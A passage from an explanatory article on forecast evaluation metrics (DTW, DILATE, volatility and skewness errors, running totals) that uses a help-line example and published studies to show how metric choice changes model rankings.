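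They check for this last problem by measuring how far the forecast's peaks move as $w$ grows and comparing this with the distance that random reordering would give. In a household with regular habits, the peaks moved very little, so the forecast was close. In an irregular household, the distances looked random up to shifts of about five hours. The error fell there because the reordering matched noise, so a low adjusted error wouldn't have shown that the forecast was good.

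### Charging for the shift separately

DTW and the adjusted error both treat a delay as free up to a limit. Another approach is to measure the error in shape and the error in timing separately. The temporal distortion index (TDI) uses the best DTW path and adds up how far it strays from the diagonal. In the version that Le Guen and Thome (2019), in *Shape and Time Distortion Loss for Training Deep Time Series Forecasting Models*, use, each pair on the path costs the square of its gap in time, divided by the square of the horizon:

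$$\text{TDI} = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{path}} \frac{(i-j)^2}{n^2}$$

| | DTW (shape) | TDI (timing) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 120 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 0.06 |
| Damped | 40 | 0 |
| Early | 140 | 0.44 |

Late's path has four pairs that are one hour apart, which gives a TDI of 4/64, so Late no longer ties with a perfect forecast. Flat has a perfect TDI because its best path never leaves the diagonal, so the TDI is only useful alongside the DTW score. The TDI also depends on how the software breaks ties. Several paths give Late a DTW score of 0, and some of them stray further from the diagonal during the quiet hours and have a higher TDI. The table uses the path closest to the diagonal.

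Le Guen and Thome combine the two numbers in a loss for training neural networks, called DILATE:

$$\text{DILATE} = \alpha \cdot \text{shape error} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{timing error}$$

Training needs a loss that changes smoothly as the forecast changes, but the best path can change abruptly. DILATE therefore uses a weighted average over all paths, giving the most weight to those with the lowest total error.

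The timing penalty could be added to the grid itself, so that the algorithm avoids paths far from the diagonal. *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (2021) explains that DILATE keeps the shape and timing terms separate because the two kinds of error get mixed up if the timing penalty influences the path. In Le Guen and Thome's tests on artificial data, versions that mixed the terms did about as well as DILATE on shape but worse on timing.

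Their main experiment trained the same networks on squared error, on DTW alone and on DILATE. These are the results of one network on heartbeat recordings, with the three columns in different units:

| Trained on | Squared error | DTW | TDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 21.2 | 17.8 | 8.3 |
| DTW alone | 75.1 | 17.1 | 27.2 |
| DILATE | 30.3 | 16.1 | 6.6 |

Training on DTW alone made the timing error more than three times as large, because the loss did not penalize late forecasts. DILATE gave the best shape and timing, but its squared error was 43% higher than that of the network trained on squared error.

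DILATE was comparable to squared-error training on squared error in three of Le Guen and Thome's six experiments, although they describe it as comparable without that qualification. On road traffic, with the simpler of their two networks, DILATE raised the squared error from 0.62 to 1.93, improved the DTW score by 6% and left the timing almost unchanged. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the user. The weight $\alpha$ has no natural value because the two errors have different units. Le Guen and Thome set it to 0.5 for two data sets and 0.8 for traffic.

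### Comparing running totals

Mubang and Hall measured approximate timing more simply, without pairing or reordering. They turned each series into a running total, divided it by its own maximum so that it rose from near 0 to 1, and computed the RMSE between the two curves. This compares the share of the day's calls that had come in by each hour. Late has 25% of its calls by the end of hour 4, when the real figure is 62.5%. By the end of hour 5, it has 69% against 81%, and after that the curves agree.

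| | RMSE | RMSE of normalised running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 0.125 |
| Late | 26.5 | 0.140 |
| Damped | 11.2 | 0.042 |
| Early | 31.6 | 0.286 |

Unlike RMSE or MAE, this metric takes into account how far off the timing is. A rush that comes one hour too early scores 0.14, one that comes two hours too early scores 0.23, and Early's, which comes three hours too early, scores 0.29. The metric needs no window and is easy to compute.

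But it is much less lenient than DTW. Late still scores worse than Flat, though by 12% rather than the 32% on RMSE. The metric is a squared error, so a forecaster who is unsure when the rush will come still does best by spreading it out. Dividing by the maximum removes volume, so a forecast of twice the actual calls in every hour would get a perfect score. The metric also assumes that the running total never falls. This is true of calls and posts, but not of temperatures or electricity prices, which can be negative.

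Comparing running totals can rank real forecasts differently from RMSE. In Mubang and Hall's test of 17 models on Twitter activity, ARIMA had a slightly lower RMSE than ARMA, a simpler relative (71.4 against 72.6), but was clearly worse on the running totals (0.160 against 0.143). The persistence baseline, which repeats yesterday's series, came last on both metrics. Its forecasts have a realistic shape, but that doesn't improve their score on the running totals.

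### How large a shift to allow

The tolerance should depend on the decision the forecast supports. The help line's extra staff can stay for an hour either side of the forecast peak, so DTW with a one-hour window suits the manager, as long as the evaluator also checks the total. With the adjusted error, $w = 1$ would still penalise Late, and $w = 2$ would forgive a rush that was two hours late. When the question is only whether the staff will be there, it may be simplest to count the days when the forecast peak came within an hour of the real one.

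The best tolerance for timing shifts can depend on how a forecast is used, even when the data are the same. *Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting in the Context of Energy Management* (2020) forecast the electricity use of 100 households by finding similar past days, and varied how far values could shift in the comparison. It then used the forecasts to control a simulated home energy system. With the most effective shift limit, the household's peak load was over 22.5% lower on average than with no shifts. Allowing shifts did not significantly cut costs further or increase the household's use of its own power.

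The daily pattern limits how large a shift a metric should allow. When Haben and colleagues let values move by more than about seven hours, morning peaks began to match afternoon ones, which no user would accept as the same event. In *Short-Term Deterministic Forecasting of Individual Household Electricity Consumption Using the Hungarian Algorithm* (2024), McClone, Botman and colleagues allowed shifts of only half an hour to two hours, so that the forecast peaks would still help predict grid congestion.

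McClone and colleagues used the shifts to choose which past weeks to learn from, but scored the forecasts with ordinary RMSE and MAE. Their RMSE was lowest when they averaged the 50 most similar cases, and averaging flattens the peaks. Compared with repeating the previous day, this version had a 10.6% lower RMSE but a 28% higher MAE. Allowing shifts within the method doesn't lead to sharp forecasts if the final score still favors smooth ones.

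Early and late errors rarely do equal harm. If the help line's staff come an hour too soon, the manager pays for an idle hour, but if they come an hour late, callers wait. Haben and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty for peaks forecast too late, since a battery has to be charged before the peak comes. Their adjusted error doesn't include one, but Le Guen and Thome's timing term can, by giving more weight to pairs on one side of the diagonal. With DTW, the evaluator can get a similar effect from a window that allows a forecast to be, for example, up to two hours early but not late at all. Late would then score 120 again, the same as Flat.

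## Volatility: the error in spread and in skewness

The person who wants a realistic simulated day for the help line needs the right mixture of quiet and busy hours, and hardly cares when the rush comes. Volatility error and skewness error measure this mixture without using the order of the hours. Mubang and Hall, and Ng and colleagues, use both to assess volatility.

Volatility error is the difference between the standard deviations of the forecast and the actual values, without its sign:

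$$\text{volatility error} = \left|\sigma_f - \sigma_y\right|$$

Late and Early have the same standard deviation as the actual day, 20 calls, so their volatility error is 0. Damped has a standard deviation of 10, so its error is 10. Flat doesn't vary, so its error is 20.

The squared volatility error is the spread part of the MSE, so the volatility error can't exceed the RMSE. The two are equal for Flat. A low RMSE therefore guarantees a low volatility error, but the reverse isn't true. Late, for example, has a volatility error of 0 and an RMSE of 26.5.

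Keeping the sign of the error distinguishes a forecast that varies too little from one that varies too much. Without the sign, the two can score the same, as Flat and a forecast with a standard deviation of 40 would. Ng and colleagues saw both faults, describing many of ARIMA's forecasts as smooth and those of the Hawkes process as "very agitated".

### Skewness

The standard deviation doesn't distinguish peaks from dips. Suppose a forecast has 70 calls in every hour except hour 4, which has 10, and hour 5, which has 50. This is the actual day turned upside down, with a dip instead of a peak. Its standard deviation is 20, the same as the actual day's, so its volatility error is 0.

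Skewness measures this difference. It is positive when a series has a few values far above its mean, and negative when it has a few far below. A series that is mostly quiet with rare spikes has a high positive skewness. The version that Mubang and Hall use is the adjusted Fisher–Pearson coefficient:

$$G_1 = \frac{n}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_t - \bar y}{s}\right)^3$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation calculated with $n-1$ instead of $n$, and it equals 21.4 for the actual day. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives the largest ones most of the weight. The busiest hour is 50 calls above the mean, which contributes 125,000. Hour 5 adds 1,000, and the six quiet hours together subtract 6,000. The sum is 120,000, which gives a skewness of 2.34.

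Skewness error is the absolute difference between the skewness of the forecast and that of the actual values. The upside-down day has a skewness of −2.34 and the actual day 2.34, so the error is 4.68.

| | RMSE | Volatility error | Skewness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | undefined |
| Late | 26.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Damped | 11.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Early | 31.6 | 0 | 0 |

Damped has a skewness error of 0 because halving a series halves both the deviations and the standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same. The error is 0 even though Damped's peak is 30 calls too low. Flat's skewness is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

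The skewness formula printed by Ng and colleagues does not cube the deviations from the mean. Uncubed deviations always sum to zero, so every series would have a skewness of 0 and every forecast would score perfectly on skewness. Their published skewness errors go as high as 3.11, so their program evidently did cube them.

Another common version, the plain coefficient, divides by the ordinary standard deviation and averages the cubes over all $n$ steps. It is 1.875 for the actual day. *Distribution shape measures*, a textbook chapter, converts the plain coefficient to the other version by multiplying it by $\sqrt{n(n-1)}/(n-2)$. This raises it by 25% for eight hourly values but by less than 1% for a week of hourly values. The two versions need different standard deviations, and using the wrong one gives a result that matches neither version.

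For counts, the two metrics partly overlap. Meer and Weeks (2024), in *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments*, show that when all values are positive, the plain skewness must exceed $\delta - 1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The help line's standard deviation equals its mean, so the limit is 0 and rules out little. If the standard deviation were three times the mean, the skewness would have to be above 2.67. A forecast with the right mean and spread for a very spiky series must therefore be strongly skewed too.

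### Any order scores the same

Neither metric uses the order of the hours. The actual day's eight values can be arranged in 56 orders, and all of them score 0 on both metrics. Early is one of these orders, and another is a day with 70 calls in hour 2 and 30 in hour 6, which has two small rushes instead of one.

The level doesn't affect these errors either. Adding 1,000 calls to every hour of a perfect forecast leaves its volatility error and skewness error at 0. A forecast can also have a volatility error of 0 with the wrong mixture of hours. For example, a forecast that alternates between 0 and 40 calls has the right total and the right standard deviation, 20, although it looks nothing like the help line's actual calls. Its skewness is 0, so its skewness error is 2.34.

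The same thing can happen across days. Suppose Monday has the usual rush and Tuesday has 10 calls in every hour, and the forecast swaps the two days. If the evaluator computes one standard deviation over both days, the volatility error is 0. If they compute one for each day and average the two absolute errors, the result is 20. As with the total error, the score depends on the period chosen.

These metrics can therefore check whether a forecast is realistic, but can't show by themselves that a forecaster has skill. Someone who copied a typical day from last month, without any information about today, would do well on both. Mubang argues that capturing bursts matters because they can be a sign of malicious activity, such as a sudden increase in the sharing of disinformation. An analyst who wants to prepare for a burst needs to know when it will come, and a forecast with a volatility error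 of 0 can still get the timing wrong.

### One spike in a quiet series

Skewness error has a further problem with short or quiet series. Suppose a series has the same value at every step except one, which is higher by $h$. With the $n-1$ version, the standard deviation is exactly $h/\sqrt{n}$. The cubed deviations add up to $h^3(n-1)(n-2)/n^2$. Putting both into the formula for $G_1$ gives

$$G_1 = \frac{n}{(n-1)(n-2)} \cdot \frac{h^3(n-1)(n-2)}{n^2} \cdot \frac{n^{3/2}}{h^3} = \sqrt{n}$$

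The height of the spike cancels out, so the skewness depends only on the length of the series, $n$. The plain coefficient equals $(n-2)/\sqrt{n-1}$. Cox (2010), in *Speaking Stata*, explains that this is also the highest skewness that any series of that length can have.

Suppose a small help line gets one call in 24 hours. The hourly counts have a skewness of $\sqrt{24}$, or 4.90. A forecast of 500 calls in one hour and none in the others has the same skewness, so its skewness error is 0. A forecast of two calls in separate hours has a skewness of 3.22 and a skewness error of 1.68. Volatility error ranks the two forecasts sensibly, at about 100 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

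The problem is just as bad for forecasts that are almost flat. If a forecast for the main help line is 20 calls in every hour except one, which has 20.01, its skewness is $\sqrt 8$, or 2.83, and its skewness error is only 0.49. Lowering that one hour to 19.99 calls, a change too small to affect staffing, makes the skewness −2.83 and the error 5.17.

The limit on skewness grows with the length of the series, so skewness errors for days and weeks aren't comparable. An otherwise constant series with one spike has a skewness of 4.90 over a day (24 hours) and 12.96 over a week (168 hours).

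Luck also has a large effect on the skewness of a short series. Cox simulated 10,000 samples of 50 values from a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with many small values and a few large ones. The distribution's true skewness is 6.18, but the samples averaged 2.62 and ranged from 0.47 to 6.73. A forecaster who knew this distribution exactly and sent in a simulated series from it could easily have a skewness error of 1 or more, purely because two samples from the same distribution differ. (The values in Cox's simulation are independent of one another, unlike the hours of a real day.)

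Another, more extreme simulation by Cox uses a lognormal distribution with a true skewness of about 8 × 10³¹. No sample of 50 values can have a plain skewness above 6.86, and the highest in the simulation reached that limit. The table of limits in the same article gives 6.98 because the code that produced it doesn't match the formula.

### Why forecasts with a low RMSE score badly

Mubang and Hall added these metrics because some forecasts had a good RMSE but looked wrong on a plot. In Mubang's example, VAM and AR, a simpler relative of ARIMA, forecast one day of Twitter activity on a Venezuelan topic. AR had the lower RMSE (89 against 97) and the lower MAE (68 against 70), but VAM's line followed a large dip in the real activity and AR's did not. VAM had the lower volatility error (22 against 63) and the lower skewness error (1.84 against 2.12).

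Dividing the squared volatility error by the squared RMSE gives the share of the MSE that comes from having the wrong spread. This was about 49% for AR and 5% for VAM, so nearly all of VAM's error came from the wrong level or timing. VAM's volatility error is also weak evidence that it captured the dip, since the score would have been the same if its dip had come in the evening. Mubang, who developed VAM, plots only two such cases from a test of 18 topics over 21 days, so they show that the conflict can happen but not how often.

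The conflict is easy to reproduce at the help line. Take again the forecaster who knows the size of the rush but not whether it will start at hour 3, 4 or 5. The standard deviation of the actual day will be 20 whichever hour it is, so the volatility errors of these three forecasts are already certain:

| | Expected MSE | Volatility error | Skewness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rush at hour 4 | 467 | 0 | 0 |
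| Mean of each hour | 267 | 8.5 | 1.71 |
| Median of each hour | 333 | 11.3 | 0.90 |

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error varies too little because it is the average of the possible days, and the standard deviation of an average of several series is never higher than the average of their standard deviations. The two are equal only if all the series rise and fall in the same proportions.

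The size of the effect depends on how well the forecast matches the timing of the series. As shown in the section on RMSE, the forecast that minimises RMSE has a standard deviation of $r\sigma_y$, so its volatility error is $(1-r)\sigma_y$. With a correlation of $r = 0.6$, that is 40% of the actual standard deviation. A forecast can minimise both RMSE and volatility error only if $r$ is 1.

Uncertainty about the level alone doesn't have this effect. If the forecaster knows the hour and size of the rush but not whether every hour will have 5 more calls or 5 fewer than usual, the mean forecast keeps the rush at full size and has a volatility error of 0.

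This makes Ng and colleagues' treatment of ARIMA look a little unfair. They chose its settings by the lowest RMSE on the validation week, which favours smooth forecasts, and then criticised it for being smooth. Choosing the settings by volatility error might have given more volatile forecasts, probably with a higher RMSE. But the choice of loss doesn't fully explain the smoothness, because VAM was also trained on squared error, using the logarithms of the counts, and in Mubang's examples its spread was much closer to the actual spread than AR's was.

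A forecaster judged only on volatility error should choose a series whose standard deviation is the median of the standard deviations they expect. Any series with that standard deviation scores equally well, including one that alternates between two values, so training a model on this metric alone would be unwise.

### The ratio of standard deviations

Volatility error is measured in calls, so a large help line dominates an average over several help lines. Dividing the forecast's standard deviation by the actual one avoids this. The ratio is 0 for Flat, 0.5 for Damped and 1 for Late and Early. The forecast varies too little if the ratio is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. An evaluator who averages over many days should average the ratio's distance from 1, because ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 would otherwise average to a perfect score.

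Hydrologists use this ratio in the Kling–Gupta efficiency, a score for models of river flow:

$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_y} - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\bar f}{\bar y} - 1\right)^2}$$

The Kling–Gupta efficiency has a maximum of 1, which a perfect forecast scores. Shrinking a forecast's ups and downs around its mean changes neither the correlation nor the mean, so the best ratio of forecast to observed standard deviation is 1, however low the correlation $r$ is. Damping a forecast below the observed spread therefore doesn't improve its score, whereas the ratio that minimizes RMSE is $r$.

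### Measures that use the order

Some measures of realism depend on the order of the hours but not on the clock time. One is autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by a number of steps. For a shift of one hour, it is the sum of each hour's deviation from the mean times the next hour's, divided by the sum of the squared deviations. This is 300/3,200, or 0.09, for both the actual day and Late. It is −0.28 for the day with 70 calls in hour 2 and 30 in hour 6, called Scrambled below, because each busy hour has quiet hours on both sides.

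A spectrum splits the variance of a series into parts for cycles of different lengths. Volatility error compares only the total variance, while comparing spectra also shows which cycles are too weak or too strong. Weather forecasters compare spectra to find the fine detail that smooth models lose. The shortest cycle in hourly data lasts two hours, one up and one down, and accounts for 6% of the variance of the actual day and 25% of Scrambled's. Late and Early have exactly the same spectrum as the actual day because each is the actual day shifted in time, with the hours that fall off one end moved to the other.

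*BITS* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for series observed at irregular intervals, adds two more measures because a nearly constant forecast can have a low MSE. Its change-point measure counts how often the forecast and the observed series each switch between rising, falling and staying level, and takes the difference between the two counts. The name is slightly misleading, since a change point in statistics usually means a lasting shift in a series' behaviour.

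| | Ratio of standard deviations | Autocorrelation at one hour | Variance in two-hour cycle | Changes of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1 | 0.09 | 6% | 3 |
| Flat | 0 | undefined | undefined | 0 |
| Late | 1 | 0.09 | 6% | 3 |
| Damped | 0.5 | 0.09 | 6% | 3 |
| Early | 1 | 0.28 | 6% | 1 |
| Scrambled | 1 | −0.28 | 25% | 5 |

Early has only one change of direction because its rush starts as the doors open, so there is no rise to count. The count doesn't depend on how large the movements are. A forecast that stays between 20 and 20.01 calls but rises and falls in the right pattern would get a perfect score.

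The other measure in BITS is the entropy ratio, which is the forecast's entropy divided by that of the actual values. Entropy measures how varied the values of a series are, and is 0 for a constant series. It is the sum of $-p\log_2 p$ over categories of values, where $p$ is the share of hours in each category. Yan and colleagues interpret a ratio well below 1 as a forecast that is too smooth, and one well above 1 as a forecast that is too noisy.

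The result depends on the categories, which the definition doesn't specify. If every distinct number of calls is its own category, the actual day has six hours in one category and one hour in each of two others, for an entropy of 1.06. Damped also has six hours of 10 calls and two other values, so its ratio is 1, which would indicate no smoothing. With categories 25 calls wide, Damped's hour of 20 calls is in the same category as the quiet hours, and its ratio drops to 0.51.

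## How much rankings change with the metric

The help-line example shows that metrics can disagree, but its forecasts are invented. The most direct evidence of how often metrics disagree when real methods forecast real series comes from Ng and colleagues, who scored the same social-media forecasts on six metrics covering volume, exact timing, approximate timing and volatility.

### Four methods on Twitter and YouTube

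The study grew out of a disagreement about baselines. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran forecasting challenges and compared entries with the shifted baseline. When Ng and colleagues submitted papers on the same work, reviewers kept asking for a comparison with ARIMA.

The data cover three subjects, each for 66 days: Venezuela's political crisis (from December 2018), the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor (from March 2020) and China's projects in East Africa (from February 2020). Ng and colleagues took five topics from each subject and counted the hourly posts about each on Twitter and on YouTube, which gave 30 series. Each forecast covered one week, or 168 hourly values.

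The comparison covered ARIMA, the Hawkes process, the shifted baseline and the plain average of the ARIMA and Hawkes forecasts. ARIMA, which predicts each hour from a weighted sum of recent hourly values and its own recent errors, took about 12 hours of computing per topic. The Hawkes process took about two minutes and the shifted baseline took none.

ARIMA had the lowest RMSE on 23 of the 30 series, but many of its forecasts look wrong when plotted. It forecast a straight line for the border dispute between China and India. For a topic about Nawaz Sharif, a former prime minister of Pakistan, the size of its swings was off by a factor of about ten. It followed the daily rhythm well on some other topics.

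Ng and colleagues also added up the five topics for each subject and platform, which gives six larger data sets. This table shows the method with the lowest error on each:

| | Total | RMSE | sMAPE | DTW | Skewness | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, Twitter | ARIMA | ARIMA | Average | ARIMA | Hawkes | Shifted |
| Venezuela, YouTube | ARIMA | ARIMA | ARIMA | Hawkes | Shifted | Shifted |
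| Corridor, Twitter | Shifted | Hawkes | Shifted | Hawkes | Hawkes | ARIMA |
| Corridor, YouTube | Shifted | Average | ARIMA | Hawkes | Hawkes | Shifted |
| East Africa, Twitter | ARIMA | ARIMA | Shifted | Shifted | Shifted | Average |
| East Africa, YouTube | Shifted | Average | Average | Hawkes | Hawkes | Shifted |

On each of the six data sets, no method is best on every metric, and the method with the lowest RMSE never has the lowest volatility error. According to the study's text, ARIMA has the best RMSE on five of the six, but this is true only if the average is excluded. The count of 23 series probably excludes the average too.

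The winners alone don't show how far the full rankings differ. Four methods make six pairs, so the six data sets give 36 pairs of methods to compare. The published scores show how often each metric prefers the same method of a pair as RMSE does:

| | Pairs on which it agrees with RMSE |
|---|---|
| sMAPE | 26 of 36 |
| Total percentage error | 25 of 36 |
| DTW | 18 of 35 (one tie) |
| Skewness error | 14 of 36 |
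| Volatility error | 10 of 36 |

Two unrelated metrics would agree on about 18 of the 35 pairs by chance. DTW agreed with RMSE about that often, while volatility error usually ranked the two methods in the opposite order from RMSE. DTW and skewness error agreed on 25 pairs, almost as many as RMSE and sMAPE did. These counts are rough because the pairs overlap and one of the four methods is an average of two others.

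### A smooth forecast with the right volatility

The Corridor posts on Twitter are an exception to the usual pattern. There, ARIMA had the worst RMSE of the four methods and the best volatility error:

| | RMSE | Volatility error |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2,083 | 133 |
| Hawkes | 767 | 447 |
| Shifted | 1,055 | 267 |
| Average | 1,030 | 208 |

(The published table marks the average as best on volatility, but ARIMA's error is lower.)

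ARIMA's total was far too high, so its high RMSE is expected. Its squared volatility error is only 0.4% of its MSE, so almost all of the MSE came from errors in level or timing.

ARIMA's good volatility score is harder to explain, because its forecast for the busiest Corridor topic, the border dispute, was a straight line. Ng and colleagues name this topic as one where ARIMA captured volatility well, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the same forecast as showing no volatility. Both descriptions can be right if the line slopes. A line that rises by 3,450 posts over a week has a standard deviation of about 1,000, although it has no peaks. A steady climb and a week of bursts can have the same standard deviation, so ARIMA probably got the right spread from the slope of its line rather than by predicting bursts.

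### One-day forecasts

For week-long forecasts, ARIMA beat the shifted baseline mainly on the total, RMSE and sMAPE, while the baseline did better on DTW, skewness and volatility. Across all six metrics, the baseline beat ARIMA in slightly more than half of the comparisons on Twitter and 59% on YouTube.

Ng and colleagues then had both methods forecast one day at a time, for each of the seven days of the test week. Fifteen topics and six metrics give 90 comparisons per platform, and the shifted baseline won 66 on Twitter and 68 on YouTube. The 2022 preprint by Ng and colleagues gives the results for each topic, which add up as follows:

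| | Shifted beats ARIMA, Twitter (of 15) | Shifted beats ARIMA, YouTube (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Total percentage error | 12 | 14 |
| RMSE | 5 | 1 |
| sMAPE | 8 | 8 |
| DTW | 15 | 15 |
| Skewness error | 13 | 15 |
| Volatility error | 13 | 15 |

On RMSE, ARIMA won 24 of the 30 comparisons, and the shifted baseline's error was 6% to 72% higher on those topics. When the same forecasts were scored with DTW, ARIMA lost all 30. Someone who reported only one metric would therefore recommend ARIMA for one-day forecasts if they chose RMSE and the shifted baseline if they chose DTW.

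The shifted baseline's advantage on the total, skewness and volatility seems to come partly from how the evaluation worked. For two quiet YouTube topics, it had zero error on all three metrics, although its RMSE was worse than ARIMA's. These topics had only about three posts a day, and repeating the previous day's count would be unlikely to match all seven daily totals exactly, so the scores must have been computed over the whole week at once.

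If so, the shifted baseline had a large advantage. Its seven daily forecasts, joined together, contain the real values for the first six test days, each a day late, plus the value for the day before the test week in place of the last day's. Unless those two days were very different, the joined forecast's total, standard deviation and skewness had to be nearly right. ARIMA had no such advantage. The shifted baseline's forecasts were still useful, since anyone could have made them in time, but these scores give it credit for days it got wrong.

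Ng and colleagues nevertheless suggest ARIMA as a good baseline for next-day activity when the previous day's data are available. *Modeling information diffusion in social media*, a review that draws on the same experiments, repeats the advice. The advice fits the RMSE results but not the results for the day-ahead total, where the shifted baseline usually won.

### What limits these results

The study had only one test week for each subject, and the series contain errors. Ng and colleagues sorted millions of posts into topics using language models trained on about 11,000 hand-labelled texts per subject. The models' F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy from 0 to 1, were 0.66 for Venezuela, 0.73 for the Corridor and 0.83 for East Africa. A method that forecasts the counts well may therefore be forecasting some of the classifier's mistakes. In the six larger data sets, the busiest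 topics also dominate.

All four methods are simple and the data are from 2018 to 2020, so the study can't show how current methods would rank. Choosing ARIMA's settings by RMSE also helped it on that metric. Even so, RMSE and the volatility metrics give very different rankings, and the difference appears on both platforms and for all three subjects.

### When every metric compares the same hours

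Some researchers have found much smaller effects. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) reviews the measures that academics and businesses use most and, in a large empirical study, compares the average ranks these measures give to forecasting methods. The differences between the measures were small, especially between measures of the same kind (percentage errors, errors relative to a baseline, or scaled errors).

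This is reassuring for anyone choosing between, say, two scaled errors. It is also consistent with the social-media results, because percentage, relative and scaled errors mostly scale the same hour-by-hour misses in different ways. Disagreements on individual series can also cancel out in average ranks.

A newer study of irregular series finds similarly small effects, though its main result appears larger. Observations in an irregular series come at uneven intervals, like a hospital patient's test results. MSE weights every observation equally, so a period with many observations counts more than an equally long period with few. If the help line recorded its calls every five minutes in the morning and once an hour in the afternoon, a morning hour would count twelve times as much as an afternoon hour.

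Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, propose a "continuous-time squared error" that weights each observation by the inverse of the local density of observations. They tested it on artificial series where they knew the true values at all times, with 90% of the test times drawn from a distribution bunched near the start of the forecast period. On both of the data sets they highlight, the new metric ranked five models in the correct order and MSE did not. On one of them, a set of weather series, the model with the lowest MSE was actually third best.

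The effect on eight real data sets was milder. Replacing MSE with the new metric changed the order of the 11 models on five data sets and the best model on two. Only 11 of the 440 pairs of models (55 per data set) swapped places, and the changes at the top were between models that were nearly tied. On intensive-care records, for example, the two leading models had errors of 0.589 and 0.594 on MSE, and 0.602 and 0.592 on the new metric. Reweighting the hours matters when the observations are very unevenly spread, but both metrics still average squared errors at the same moments.

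*QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 1,290 series of traffic from Alipay, the Chinese payment platform. It used 18 settings that varied the length of the past data, the horizon and whether related series were forecast together. In each case it ranked the models from 1 to 10, once by MAE and once by MSE, and then averaged the ranks.

To compare the two orders, they used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

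$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two metrics. For the ten models, the squared differences add up to 44, so $\rho$ is 1 − 264/990, or about 0.73. CrossFormer ranked first on both metrics, and the same three models ranked last. Xue and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the metric.

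That is true of the top and the bottom, but these are the models whose places are easiest to determine. The six in between moved a lot:

| | Type | Place by MAE | Place by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Foundation | 2 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation | 3 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Deep learning | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | Foundation | 5 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Deep learning | 6 | 3 |
| TSMixer | Deep learning | 7 | 4 |

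Among these six alone, the correlation is −0.26. All three foundation models, which were trained on large collections of other series but not on the Alipay data, fell by two or three places when ranked by MSE instead of MAE. The three deep-learning models among the six, which Xue and colleagues trained on Alipay data, all rose. Foundation models take three of the top five places by MAE but rank behind four of the five deep-learning models by MSE.

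Xue and colleagues explain the changes in ranking by the greater weight that MSE gives to large errors. Training could also be part of the reason. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that comparing a model trained on absolute error with competitors trained on squared error is unfair, because each model has an advantage on the metric it was trained on. Xue and colleagues did not choose the losses for the foundation models, which were pretrained. If these models' forecasts are closer to medians than to means, the models should do relatively well on MAE and badly on MSE.

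Agreement also depended on the kind of series. The correlation was above 0.95 for two of the benchmark's eight kinds, both fairly predictable, but fell to 0.44 for very noisy series with a strong trend and a strong daily cycle. For a single series in a single setting, the same model had the lowest MAE and the lowest MSE only 54% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of cases therefore overstates how well the two metrics agree for a user with one series to forecast.

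### Why pointwise metrics tend to agree

RMSE, MAE, WAPE and MASE are pointwise metrics, which compare each forecast value with the actual value at the same step. If one forecast is at least as close as another in every hour, it can't score worse on any of them. They can rank two forecasts differently only when each is closer in some hours, because they weight those hours differently. sMAPE can be an exception because it also depends on whether a miss is too high or too low, but a large improvement in every hour will usually improve it too.

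DTW and volatility error don't follow this rule. The forecast called Halfway here is the hour-by-hour average of Late and the actual day at the help line, which gives 10, 10, 10, 40, 50, 20, 10 and 10 calls. Its error in each hour is half of Late's, and its total is the same.

| | Total error | MAE | RMSE | sMAPE | DTW | Volatility error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0% | 15 | 26.5 | 41.3% | 0 | 0 |
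| Halfway | 0% | 7.5 | 13.2 | 21.4% | 60 | 5 |

Halfway is better than Late on all three pointwise metrics and worse on the other two. Halfway's rush is lower and longer than the real one, so stretching in time cannot make the two match. Halfway uses the actual values, so no forecaster could make it, but averaging two real forecasts works in much the same way.

Averaging the ARIMA and Hawkes process forecasts can lower RMSE but increase volatility error. The MSE of an average of two forecasts can never be higher than the average of their two MSEs. On YouTube, the averaged forecast had a lower RMSE than either of its parts for both the Corridor (1.52, against 1.54 and 1.57) and East Africa (2.64, against 2.80 and 3.42). Averaging also tends to flatten peaks that come at different times, and on both Venezuelan data sets the averaged forecast had a larger volatility error than either of its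 parts. But on Twitter posts about East Africa, it had the lowest volatility error of the four methods, which is possible if one of its parts varied too much.

The double penalty applies to all the common pointwise metrics, so smooth forecasts tend to do well on all of them. This would explain why ARIMA did well on RMSE and often on sMAPE, and why the shifted baseline, which always has realistic peaks, did better on DTW and volatility.

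The total percentage error is not a pointwise metric, but it agreed with RMSE on 25 of 36 pairs. The size of the average error cannot exceed the RMSE, so a forecast with a very bad total also has a high RMSE. ARIMA's forecast of the Corridor posts on Twitter was the worst of the four on both metrics. A high RMSE doesn't imply a bad total, as Late and Early show, and the agreement disappears when all the methods have roughly the right level.

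### A reversal that the metric doesn't explain

The choice of metric is only one of the decisions that affect a ranking, and sometimes it is a minor one. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) tested forecasting methods at their employer, Field Nation, which connects businesses with technicians. The methods forecast the monthly value of work for each of 1,887 business customers. The company's own method takes the value for the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth.

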